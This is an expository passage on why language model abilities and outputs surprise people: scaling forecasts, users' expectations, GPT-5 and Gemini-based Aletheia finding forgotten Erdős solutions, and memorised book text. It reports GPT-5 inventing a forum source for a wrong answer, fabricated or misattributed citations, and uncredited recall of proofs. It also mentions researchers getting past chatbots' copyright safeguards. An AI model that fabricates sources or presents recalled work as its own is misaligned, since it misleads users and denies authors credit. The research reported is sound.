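If the pattern holds at larger sizes, part of a developer's surprise comes from randomness in the training seed that no amount of reading could remove. Before training, the developer can at best estimate the probability that the model will gain an ability, and can find out whether it did by testing the trained model.

As expected, jumps disappear when results are averaged over many models. Sun and Wang (2025), as described by Berti and colleagues, analysed two sets of publicly listed models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, on twelve tests. They found no sharp transition on any test, only gradual and uneven curves, some of which fell at large sizes. But if each family of models jumps at a different size, the average will rise gently anyway, so this finding is of little use for predicting what any one developer will see.

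### Forecasting a particular test

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presented the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. This dispute matters less for forecasting than it seems to, because many curves are hard to extrapolate even when they contain no jump.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier project that had tested models of various sizes on 46 tasks. Performance followed the loss closely enough to extend the trend to larger models on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, which were ordinary, widely used tests, performance rose and then fell, got worse with size, jumped, scattered, or showed no trend.

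Small changes to an experiment could also change the kind of curve. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, performance went up and down with scale in the earlier project but followed a clean trend in another project that trained on some of the same text. The two differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues caution that their data came from these two projects, which may share faults, and add that better techniques may eventually make such forecasts routine.

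Average performance across many tasks remains easier to predict than performance on any one of them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites work by Owen (2024), who could predict overall performance on BIG-Bench but not performance on its individual tasks. Better metrics also help, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes extrapolating performance on particular tasks as a challenge, even with carefully built metrics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports a more hopeful finding from earlier work, that accuracy often follows a simple power law when researchers tightly control the training conditions.

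In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on a related regularity, that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. They add that those abilities may still be hard to predict. A developer can therefore predict a planned model's abilities from an existing model with the same data and loss, but no such model exists for a system that will be better than all its predecessors. Berti and colleagues also cite a case in which two models had matching losses but very different abilities after a change in the kind of text.

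### Abilities that nobody tested

All of these forecasts were for tests that already existed. A model accepts any text as input, so it can have an ability for months before anyone asks for it. Ganguli and colleagues say that entire areas of competence may stay unknown until someone enters an input that draws on them.

GPT-3 is the standard example. Bowman describes two of its most important abilities, learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt and solving harder problems when asked to write out its reasoning step by step. Its developers appear to have discovered only after training the model that the examples were useful on practical tasks. Researchers discovered that step-by-step reasoning helped several months after the public had started using GPT-3. The weights had not changed in the meantime; people had not thought to ask for the reasoning. Bowman compares training a new model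 to "buying a mystery box".

Restricting a model to one use doesn't necessarily stop people from using its other abilities. The company behind the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models descriptions of defendants from a Florida county and asked them to predict who would reoffend, to show how far an unplanned use could go. Nobody had built the models for this, and the researchers think nobody should use them for it.

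### What users expect after seeing one answer

Without a battery of tests, users try a few questions, see how the model does, and guess how it will do on others. The 28 people who tried to predict GPT-4's answers to reworded questions did poorly, and a much larger study shows how such guesses go wrong.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people online how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a given question correctly. They then showed each person how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, 57 from MMLU and 22 from a set of hard BIG-Bench tests, and participants gave 18,972 responses. The researchers use the term "human generalisation function" for how people use a model's right and wrong answers to predict how it will do on other questions.

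Most pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate. For example, a correct answer about a television comedy did not change people's confidence in the model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a predictor on the early responses and used it to pick pairs that were more likely to change an estimate. People were fairly consistent, and when given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, the predictor could tell which was which 81% of the time. It predicted that people would change their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

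In three cases, people who saw Llama-2, with 70 billion parameters, answer one question correctly became more confident that it would answer a second, which it then got wrong. It worked out a household's marginal propensity to consume but failed a piece of basic arithmetic. It tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps but got a nearly identical problem wrong. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality rested on but failed to identify which of two simple stories described a clear wrong. Such inferences would work well for judging a person, since someone who can work out a marginal propensity to consume can nearly always do basic arithmetic.

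A stronger model can do worse in use if its extra abilities lead people to expect too much of it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If a user works out what the first model can do and gives it only arithmetic, it will be right every time. If the user sees the second model handle multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of questions from the three areas, it will be right only two times in three.

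To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched the answers of eight of them. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the probability that people gave to a right answer, then the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

averaged over pairs of questions and rescaled so that perfect expectations score 1. The weight α says how much a wrong answer matters. It also corresponds to a threshold, α/(1 + α), for how sure a person has to be before using the model. At α = 1 people use the model when they think it more likely right than wrong, and at α = 99 only when they are 99% sure.

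| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 did best when mistakes had minor consequences and worst when the consequences were serious. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

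The table does show the reversal, but it is tiny. At the 99% threshold all eight models score between 0.379 and 0.392, and each score comes from only 500 sampled pairs, so noise could account for much of the ordering. The similarity of the scores is more interesting than their order. Because wrong answers carry so much weight at this threshold, each score is close to the average doubt that people had about the questions the model got wrong. A score near 0.38 means that, on average, they gave the model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. This was as true of GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, as of weaker models like Alpaca, even though GPT-4 made fewer mistakes.

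The study has other limits. The beliefs in the table are the trained predictor's estimates of what people believe. Participants saw one answer before giving their new estimate, while regular users see hundreds. The models date from 2023 or earlier, when people had had little time to learn their quirks.

### Mistakes on easy questions

Newer models make far fewer mistakes of the kind that Llama-2 made, but the remaining ones still occur in unexpected places. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked by hand the questions in tests that leading models had nearly mastered. On most of the tests, most of the apparent errors came from faults in the questions or answer keys. With these faults cleaned up, almost every model still made real mistakes on almost every test, although the tasks were simple. A person with the same scores on hard questions would presumably make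 such mistakes too when tired or careless, but other people have some idea of when to expect them.

A model that usually follows an instruction can also fail when the wording changes slightly. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with reliable@10, a stricter measure of how consistently a model succeeds across slight variations. On instructions about the number of words in an answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 96% for ordinary accuracy and 88% on reliable@10. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, scored 83.1% and 40%. A user who tried Qwen3-32B once on such an instruction would most likely see it succeed and then trust it far too much.

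GPT-5's smaller drop suggests that stronger models are becoming easier to predict on this kind of task, in the limited sense that one success better predicts the next. This seems to conflict with the idea that stronger models mislead people more, but they could both be true, because the drop concerns variations on a single instruction, whereas the idea is about generalizing from one subject to another.

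### Evidence from reading times

Vafa and colleagues' survey measured expectations by asking people to report them. Psychologists can also measure surprise by timing how long people take to read. Readers spend less time on words they expect, and studies that Oh and Linzen cite find a logarithmic relationship between a word's probability and its reading time, so reading time grows roughly linearly with surprise in bits.

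The experiments record how long readers spend on each word. In some, readers press a key to reveal the next word, and a computer times the gaps between presses. In others, a camera tracks how long their eyes rest on each word. Researchers then use a language model to compute how unexpected each word is, and check how much this measure improves a statistical prediction of the reading times.

Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also matched people's reading times better, but since then the relationship has reversed. Oh and Linzen tested a large set of models on stories and articles that people read by pressing keys, and on newspaper editorials that people read while a camera tracked their eyes. In both, the match to reading times improves with a model's accuracy up to a point and then gets steadily worse, because the more accurate models give high probabilities to words that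 slow readers down.

The gap is clearest for proper names. Names such as Tupelo, in a sentence about Elvis Presley's birthplace, were much less surprising to larger models than to readers, and the difference grew with model size. A reader who never learned where Presley was born can only guess among plausible cities, while the model puts most of its probability on the right one. In the terms of the bridge example, this is ignorance on the reader's side, and it appears where the corpus contains a fact that many readers never learned.

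Two other studies suggest the same thing. A 2023 study by Oh and Schuler, which Oh and Linzen cite, found that models trained on about two billion tokens best matched people's reading times. That is roughly 1.3 billion words, less than twice what someone would read in 70 years at two hours a day. The second study found that extra training on biology and physics textbooks made models better at predicting how experts in those subjects read, but too much of it made them worse, as though the models had learned more about the subjects than the experts had.

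Oh and Linzen call the evidence observational and preliminary, because nobody has yet checked what each reader knew before timing them. Training on less text also changes a model in many ways besides limiting its facts. Some of the mismatch doesn't come from the corpus at all. In the sentence "The old man the boat", most readers take "man" for a noun and have to start again when they reach "the boat" (the old people are the ones who man it). Models predict only mild difficulty here, perhaps because they can consider several readings of a sentence at once. Restricting a model's access to earlier words brings its predictions closer to people's reading times, which suggests that its short-term memory explains part of the mismatch. Nobody has worked out how much of the mismatch comes from each cause.

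These experiments also use text that people wrote, not a model's answers. But a reader surprised by "Tupelo" in a magazine would presumably be just as surprised by it in a chatbot's reply. If so, the surprise that comes from not knowing facts occurs mostly at names and other specific details, and very little at an answer's grammar or general meaning.

### Forecasters

Professional forecasters have also had trouble with language models. Bowman describes a competition that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised in the summer of 2021, in which they had to predict the best performance of language models on two tests in each of the next four years. They had access to experts and plenty of evidence, as well as a cash incentive.

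By the summer of 2022, the results were well beyond the consensus forecast for 2024. In early 2023, GPT-4 beat the forecast for 2025 on the one test for which OpenAI had published a score. The forecasters had underestimated progress by two years or more. Bowman thinks that experts in general have often made the same mistake, though he knew of no precise evaluation of their forecasts.

The contest is limited evidence, since it is several years old and covered only two tests and one group of forecasters. But it does show that careful people with good information can be surprised by a model's general performance, even though scaling laws make the loss predictable. A developer who uses a scaling law already knows how much data and computation the next model will get. In 2021, the forecasters had to guess how much companies would later spend, which new methods they would find, and how a lower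 loss would translate into scores on the two tests.

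## When a model recalls what people have forgotten

A model's answer can surprise even experts when it was published decades ago and has since been forgotten. This happened in October 2025 with a list of mathematical problems, and OpenAI at first announced the old answers as new. The ability to recall published work also causes trouble when a model reproduces someone else's proof without naming the source, or whole pages of a book that its developers have no right to copy.

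### What "open" meant on the Erdős list

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters to colleagues. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them in 2023 for his own use, because he found it hard to track which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. He put the list on a website, Erdős Problems, which gives each problem a page and a status such as "open" or "solved".

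A disclaimer under each open problem says that the status reflects Bloom's current belief, that he may not know of papers that solve the problem, and that readers should do their own search before spending much effort on it. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke take "open" to mean that at least one professional has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 and recommended it to friends before he found that a 1976 paper had solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", would fit hundreds of other papers.

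Solutions to the smaller Erdős problems are easily lost because they are rarely worth submitting to a journal and other mathematicians rarely cite them (Howlett, 2026, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*). At the end of October 2025, the Erdős problems site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open.

### The GPT-5 episode

One evening that month, Sawhney was browsing the site and thought that problem 339 looked too easy to be open. The problem starts with a set of whole numbers for which every large enough number is a sum of at most r members. It asks whether the sums of exactly r different members must make up a lasting share of all whole numbers. Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed it in a 100-page paper full of other problems. About 700 later works cite that paper, so searching them by hand for the answer would take a very long time. Sawhney gave GPT-5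 Pro, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, a screenshot of the page, and it found the solution on the first try.

Sawhney and Sellke, who was on leave from his university to work at OpenAI, then gave GPT-5 a link to or a screenshot of every open problem. They told it to search the internet for a solution even though the site listed the problem as open. It found published solutions to ten problems and substantial partial results on ten more.

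eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) reconstructs how the news spread. On 12 October, OpenAI's Sebastien Bubeck wrote that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" problem 339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke then wrote that the model had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, turned this into "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called that "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had found papers that he personally did not know about, and Weil deleted his post.

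Weil was wrong to take the label literally, but the finding that remained after the correction was good. In the terms of the bridge example, nearly all of the mathematicians' surprise came from ignorance that a single document could remove, and nobody had known which one.

### How GPT-5 found the papers

GPT-5 found these papers by searching the web, so this was retrieval. Its training also mattered, because several of the papers use different words from the problems they solve.

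Problem 515 is to determine whether, for a certain kind of function f, there is always a path to infinity along which a particular integral stays finite. The 1984 paper that settles it doesn't mention Erdős or his problem. It is about subharmonic functions, whose value at the centre of any circle is at most their average around it. The paper's general theorem covers the problem as a special case because the logarithm of |f| is subharmonic, which is a textbook fact. Someone who searched for the integral in the problem would have had a hard time finding the paper. GPT-5 later located a 256-page survey in which the connection appears on page 27.

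The answer to problem 1043 was in the right place but easy to miss. The problem is whether, for every polynomial with leading coefficient 1, the region of the plane where its absolute value is at most 1 casts a shadow no longer than 2 in some direction. In 1961 Christian Pommerenke showed that the answer is no by describing a region whose shadow is longer than 2.386 in every direction. He did so in a brief comment between two theorems, which the published review of his paper overlooked, and the main work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 translated that earlier paper and explained its proofs to Sawhney and Sellke so that they could check them.

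Problem 750 asks for large sets of points in a network that have no links between them. A 1982 paper had shown how to find, among any m points of a suitable network, nearly m points that split into two groups with no links inside either group. GPT-5 added the observation that the larger group must contain nearly half of the m points, which makes it the kind of set the problem asks for.

Sawhney and Sellke credit these finds to a genuine understanding of mathematics. Problem 515 requires less than that, since a model could have made the connection just by learning the names two fields use for the same thing, much as it can connect limes with phytophotodermatitis.

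Other mathematicians soon began posting failed searches on the site as evidence that a problem was still unsolved, but this evidence is weak. Two months later, a Google system found explicit published solutions to five problems that the site still listed as open. GPT-5 had presumably searched for solutions to most of those problems in October without finding them.

### Seven hundred problems and thirteen answers

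Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested the Google system more systematically in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In the first week of December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a research program built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems then listed as open. Aletheia includes a checker that filters out draft answers it rates as wrong. A team of mathematicians then graded the remaining answers.

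| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that the checker judged potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely grade | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the problem Erdős meant | 13 |

The 12 answers missing from the third row were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the 200 answers that people could grade, 68.5% were wrong even though they had passed the automatic check.

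Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. Mathematicians use some terms in more than one sense, and nobody had told Aletheia which senses Bloom's site used. Someone had left out a condition when copying other problems. In at least one case, problem 75, Erdős had misstated his own question in the paper that the site followed.

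Feng and colleagues first counted five of the 13 good answers as seemingly new and eight as already in the literature. In their revised version of 5 February 2026, the counts are four and nine. They reclassified the answer to problem 935 after Wouter van Doorn, one of the site's most active contributors, noticed that he had posted the same construction in November on the page of a different problem.

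Of the nine answers already in the literature, Aletheia cited the published solution for five. For the rest, it wrote out a solution, and people later found an earlier one. Feng and colleagues say that none of the four new answers would make a research paper on its own and that some are at the level of student exercises. They say the problems stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and think it plausible that people had already found even the new solutions but not bothered to publish them.

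A later test supports this reading. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than those of 2025, solved about two of them (3%) on a budget of $300 per problem. Models have also produced important new results, such as OpenAI's May 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. But Howlett reports that the early progress, in which AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column by February 2026, came mainly from literature search.

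### Why the library took longer than the proofs

The longest step of the project was finding out whether each of the 13 solutions addressed the intended problem and whether someone had already published it. This took longer than checking the solutions for errors.

A proof is a finite text, and a competent reader can go through it line by line. They may still disagree about it. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051, and one of them rejected a step that the other four thought standard. But to show that a result is new, someone has to establish that it appears nowhere, and there is no complete list of places to look. Earlier solutions turned up in some odd ones:

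- Problem 397 was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- Most of the solution to problem 659 was in a 2014 blog post.
- Problem 1089 had its answer in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper by Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai, who seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question.

Problem 397 shows how elementary a forgotten solution can be. A central binomial coefficient, written C(2m, m), is the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. Erdős and Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways for a product of such numbers to equal a different product of the same kind. Aletheia answered that there are infinitely many, and gave a recipe that works for every whole number k from 3 upwards. For k = 3 it gives

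C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50) = C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49).

The equation 20 × 70 × C(100, 50) = 6 × 924 × C(98, 49) holds because C(100, 50) is exactly 3.96 times C(98, 49). The small factors multiply to 1,400 on the left and 5,544 on the right, and 1,400 × 3.96 = 5,544. Someone on a forum for olympiad contestants had called the olympiad question too easy. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that GPT-5.2 Pro also produced a proof for this problem before anyone noticed the olympiad question.

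Feng and colleagues at one point believed that nine of their answers were new. That number fell to five and then four as they searched further, sent the solutions to outside experts and finally published them. It fell each time because answers turned up in the existing literature, not because the mathematics was wrong. Proof-checking software would not have helped, because it can confirm that a proof is valid but not that it is new.

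Even the author of a result can forget it. Erdős and Graham posed problem 333 in 1980, but its answer follows almost immediately from a theorem Erdős had published with Donald Newman in 1977. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof by GPT-5.2 and announced that this was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved without help. A few hours later, another user pointed to the 1977 paper.

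Something similar happened in February 2026 with First Proof, a test in which 11 mathematicians challenged AI systems to prove results that the mathematicians had proved but not yet published. They had first tried the questions on language models to check that no answers were already available. A partial proof of the problem contributed by Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, soon turned up in an archived copy of his own website.

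### Recall without the source

When Aletheia cites a published solution, the mathematician who wrote it gets the credit. The four answers that it seemed to work out for itself are more troubling. Feng and colleagues searched the logs of its reasoning and confirmed that it had not opened the earlier solutions while working, but the logs don't record which texts shaped its weights during training. The team calls the risk "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that a model reproduces knowledge from its training without acknowledging the source. This can happen without a subconscious mind if the weights retain an argument and the model presents it without a citation.

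Feng and colleagues' most suspicious case is Problem 1089, which asks how many points in d-dimensional space it takes to guarantee at least n different distances between them. In the plane, three points can all be equally far apart, but four cannot, so guaranteeing two distances takes four points. Erdős wanted to know how this number grows with the dimension. In its logs, Aletheia never opens the 1981 paper that contains the answer, but it mentions that paper's sequel many times. Feng and colleagues think Aletheia very likely recalled the answer without saying so.

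On problem 935, by contrast, the evidence suggests that Aletheia did not copy its proof. Van Doorn posted his construction after the training cutoff of the model behind Aletheia, and according to the logs, Aletheia did not visit the page. It presumably reached the same construction because the argument is standard (the team puts it at the level of a graduate exercise). Resemblance alone therefore cannot show whether a model copied a proof or found it independently.

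*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes a case in which the resemblance was exact. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 how many parity checks, the equations that define an error-correcting code, they would need to keep certain patterns out of a code built on n points. GPT-5 at first kept answering that they would need about n. One of its faulty arguments was a false claim that one of the two had asked this on a web forum and been told so. When they challenged it, it produced a short, correct proof that they would need at least n/2, rounded down. They then found a construction that needs no more than that, and believed they had settled a question they had wondered about for years.

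Noga Alon of Princeton had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, and GPT-5's half of the proof was identical to his. After the two specialists learned of Alon's paper, they asked GPT-5 Pro in a new conversation whether it knew anything about the question, and it named the paper and the theorem. It is unclear whether the model recalled the reference or looked it up. The episode shows that a model can give a real proof and, in the same exchange, invent a source for a wrong answer. The two specialists recognised neither the proof nor its origin.

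One possible explanation is that a model's weights can retain a paper's content better than its bibliographic details. The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes in the same collection how he asked GPT-5 Pro for more detail about a theorem it had used. It gave him a nonexistent reference by an author who had written on closely related topics. After he complained, it cited a real, highly relevant paper but named the wrong authors. This is a single anecdote, but it is what one would expect if the model had retained the mathematics and filled in the missing names with plausible ones.

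### Passages stored word for word

Sometimes a model reproduces the wording of a text as well as its ideas. Verbatim memorisation means the weights encode a passage closely enough for someone to reconstruct it word for word. Researchers call it extraction when the passage appears in a model's output.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, describe the usual test. Researchers take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Because sampling makes the result vary, Cooper and colleagues calculate the probability of an exact continuation:

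p = P(token 51 | tokens 1 to 50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1 to 51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1 to 99)

Small chances of error at each token add up, as they do with the digits of a long sum, so an average probability of 90% per token gives a p of only 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted when p is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

They applied this to 200 books and 14 models whose weights are public. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the largest Meta model they tested, had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection. But it had memorised a few books almost entirely, including George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It could produce a near-perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from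 only the opening words of the first chapter.

The table compares that novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who is suing Meta. It shows how much of each book lies in passages that the model would continue word for word at least 1%, 10% or 50% of the time.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
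| | Sandman Slim | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 (65 billion) | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| | Sandman Slim | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia (12 billion) | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| | Sandman Slim | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

To check that the method detects memorization rather than lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues ran it on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. For one, the romance *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the test detected only the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Every other passage had a probability below 0.0000000000001%. A high probability for a distinctive passage is therefore strong evidence that the model saw it in training.

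When a model has memorised a passage, its output is almost no longer random. If it has a 50% chance of reproducing a 50-token continuation exactly, it gives each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. Any surprise that remains comes almost entirely from the reader not knowing the text, and someone who knows the book by heart could predict the output as well as the model does.

### Commercial chatbots

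Companies that sell access to chatbots train them to refuse to reproduce copyrighted text, and filter their output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether these safeguards worked on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a book's opening and repeatedly asked it to continue. Two models complied, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of the other two.

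The researchers counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. By this measure they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok were the two that had complied. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and report the best single run. Across the 11 copyrighted books in the study, most runs recovered 10% or less. The researchers recovered nothing from a novel published after the models' training.

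All four models are now old, and extracting Harry Potter from Claude cost about $120 in fees, far more than buying the book. The results matter more for the law, because courts are deciding whether a model that has memorised a book is itself an illegal copy. A German court ruled that it can be, in a case the music-rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. That ruling is under appeal. Judges in two American cases found that training can be lawful, and noted that the writers who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Cooper and colleagues think their findings don't fully support either side, since a model may have memorised one plaintiff's novel and almost none of another's.

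### Copies that nobody asked for

In both studies, researchers set out to extract a known book. But a user who gets a copied passage without asking for it may not recognise it as copied.

Two developers' tests suggest that models rarely repeat ordinary training text word for word. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a large collection of Portuguese web pages and a test that gave models trained on it the first half of documents from the collection. In more than 99% of cases, the model's continuation matched the real second half for no more than six words in a row. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports little word-for-word copying on average in a similar test on 965 documents in many languages. Most users don't begin by pasting in half of a training document, so they should see even less copying. But these are averages, and the averages in Cooper and colleagues' study also looked reassuring.

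The worry is greater with computer code, because a programmer who asks for a function can't easily tell whether the model wrote it or copied it from somebody's project. A match doesn't prove copying, since much code is so conventional that two programmers would write it the same way. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares a model trained on a given collection of code with a reference model that was not, and counts a function as memorised only if the first model reproduces it closely and the second does not. This excludes many apparent copies, although the reference model may have produced some of them because its own training data contained near-identical code.

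Recall of personal data is harder to measure. Neither book study covers it, and Ahmed and colleagues' method would miss it because it ignores anything shorter than 100 words, while a phone number or home address takes only a line. A model may also paraphrase the details of someone's life, which does the same harm without matching any text. Unlike a reader handed a page of a famous novel, a user who receives a stranger's address can't tell from the answer alone whether it is real. If it is real, the answer has harmed someone's privacy, and if it is fabricated, whoever lives there may get an unwelcome visitor.

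### What decides whether a model recalls an item

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) lists the main influences on memorization identified by earlier research as repetition in the training data, the size of the model and the length of training. The evidence is strongest for repetition. In the TildeOpen test, an Estonian medical text stood out because the training data contained it three times in Estonian, twice more in collections of parallel translations, and again in other languages. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. In one such book, it could complete only widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a sentence from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Repetition elsewhere on the web had been enough for the model to memorize them. Repetition probably also explains why models can recall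 Harry Potter, which fans quote widely.

Repetition explains the Erdős cases less well. Hardly anyone had repeated the Bannais' remark, though their later papers covered the same material. A model may need only a few related versions of an idea to reproduce it, although it usually needs many identical copies of a text to reproduce the wording.

A distinctive prompt can help a model recall what it has stored. An opening such as "once upon a time" fits thousands of stories, so it doesn't point to any one of them, while a sentence full of unusual names may fit only one. Cooper and colleagues varied the length of the opening from 25 to 800 tokens and found that longer ones brought out more memorised text, though with diminishing returns, and that some passages never came out. A distinctive question can help in the same way. Guruswami and Gopalan's exact description of their codes probably helped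 to bring out Alon's proof, and a vaguer question might not have.

Larger models generally memorise more. In the code study, a model with 7 billion parameters memorised up to 50% less than a larger one trained on the same data. But size alone doesn't predict how much of a particular text a model has memorised. Llama 1 and Llama 3.1 in the table above are almost the same size, but at the 1% level the newer model had memorised more than three times as much of Harry Potter, so something else about its training must explain the difference. At the 50% level, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia had memorised slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than a Llama model nearly six times its size.

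*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) used a shorter version of the 50-token test to track memorisation in the Pythia models during training, and found that much of it happens early. Developers who have the corpus can roughly guess which items a model will recall by counting the copies of each and considering the model's size, but Cooper and colleagues write that nobody fully understands why training stores some passages word for word and not others.

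## When a model combines facts that no one had put together

Each of the forgotten Erdős solutions was in a published document. A model can also give an answer that no document contains, when several documents together imply it and nobody has drawn the conclusion. Someone who had read any one of those documents would still be surprised by the answer.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called results of this kind "undiscovered public knowledge". His first example came from two groups of medical papers. One group reported that dietary fish oil changes the blood, for instance by making it less viscous. The other reported abnormally viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers go into spasm in the cold. Together they suggest that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In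 *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (1987), Swanson compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's and found no citations that would have led a reader from one group to the other.

*Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes the general pattern. One body of papers shows that A influences B, another shows that B influences C, and anyone who read both could conclude that A might influence C. If neither body cites the other and no third paper cites both, nobody may ever have considered them together. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) also lists an overlooked refutation of a hypothesis, and many weak pieces of evidence that would be convincing if combined.

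A chain like this gives researchers a reason to run a test, but it doesn't prove anything. Two years after the original analysis, Swanson could cite a controlled trial in 32 Raynaud's patients, which suggested that fish oil supplements improve tolerance of cold and delay the spasms. He had also inferred from eleven indirect connections that a lack of magnesium might play a part in migraine, and more than 12 research groups later reported evidence for this. But an indirect link can also conflict with other evidence. Clinical evidence suggested that the painkiller indomethacin might protect people against Alzheimer's disease, while an indirect link that Swanson and Smalheiser found suggested that the drug could make patients' thinking worse.

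Researchers miss these links because they specialise and because there are so many possible pairs. MEDLINE, the medical database that Swanson and Smalheiser searched, held 8 million records in 1996, which makes 32 trillion pairs. Someone who checked one pair a second would need about a million years. Their software narrowed the search by listing the words that two sets of article titles shared, after removing about 5,000 words too common to be useful. An expert then had to judge which shared words meant anything.

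That judgement is hard to automate. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked every topic indirectly connected to Raynaud's by the number of intermediate topics they shared. Fish oil came 1,025th, and magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine. Swanson hadn't found these links by starting from the disease and ranking everything. In the bridge example, one report would have removed most of the user's surprise, but a doctor surprised by the fish oil result in 1986 could have had every relevant paper in the library and still lacked the most useful information, that the research on fish oil and the research on Raynaud's belonged together.

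### Combining facts from the weights alone

A model trained on both sets of papers could combine their facts in several ways. It could search for the papers and read them in its context window, or write out a chain of reasoning from what it remembers. It might also combine the facts without writing out any intermediate steps, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, an introduction to the subject, gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and telling it to answer immediately. To answer "Camilo José Cela", the model has to connect Swift to 1989 and 1989 to the prize. The year is the B in Swanson's pattern.

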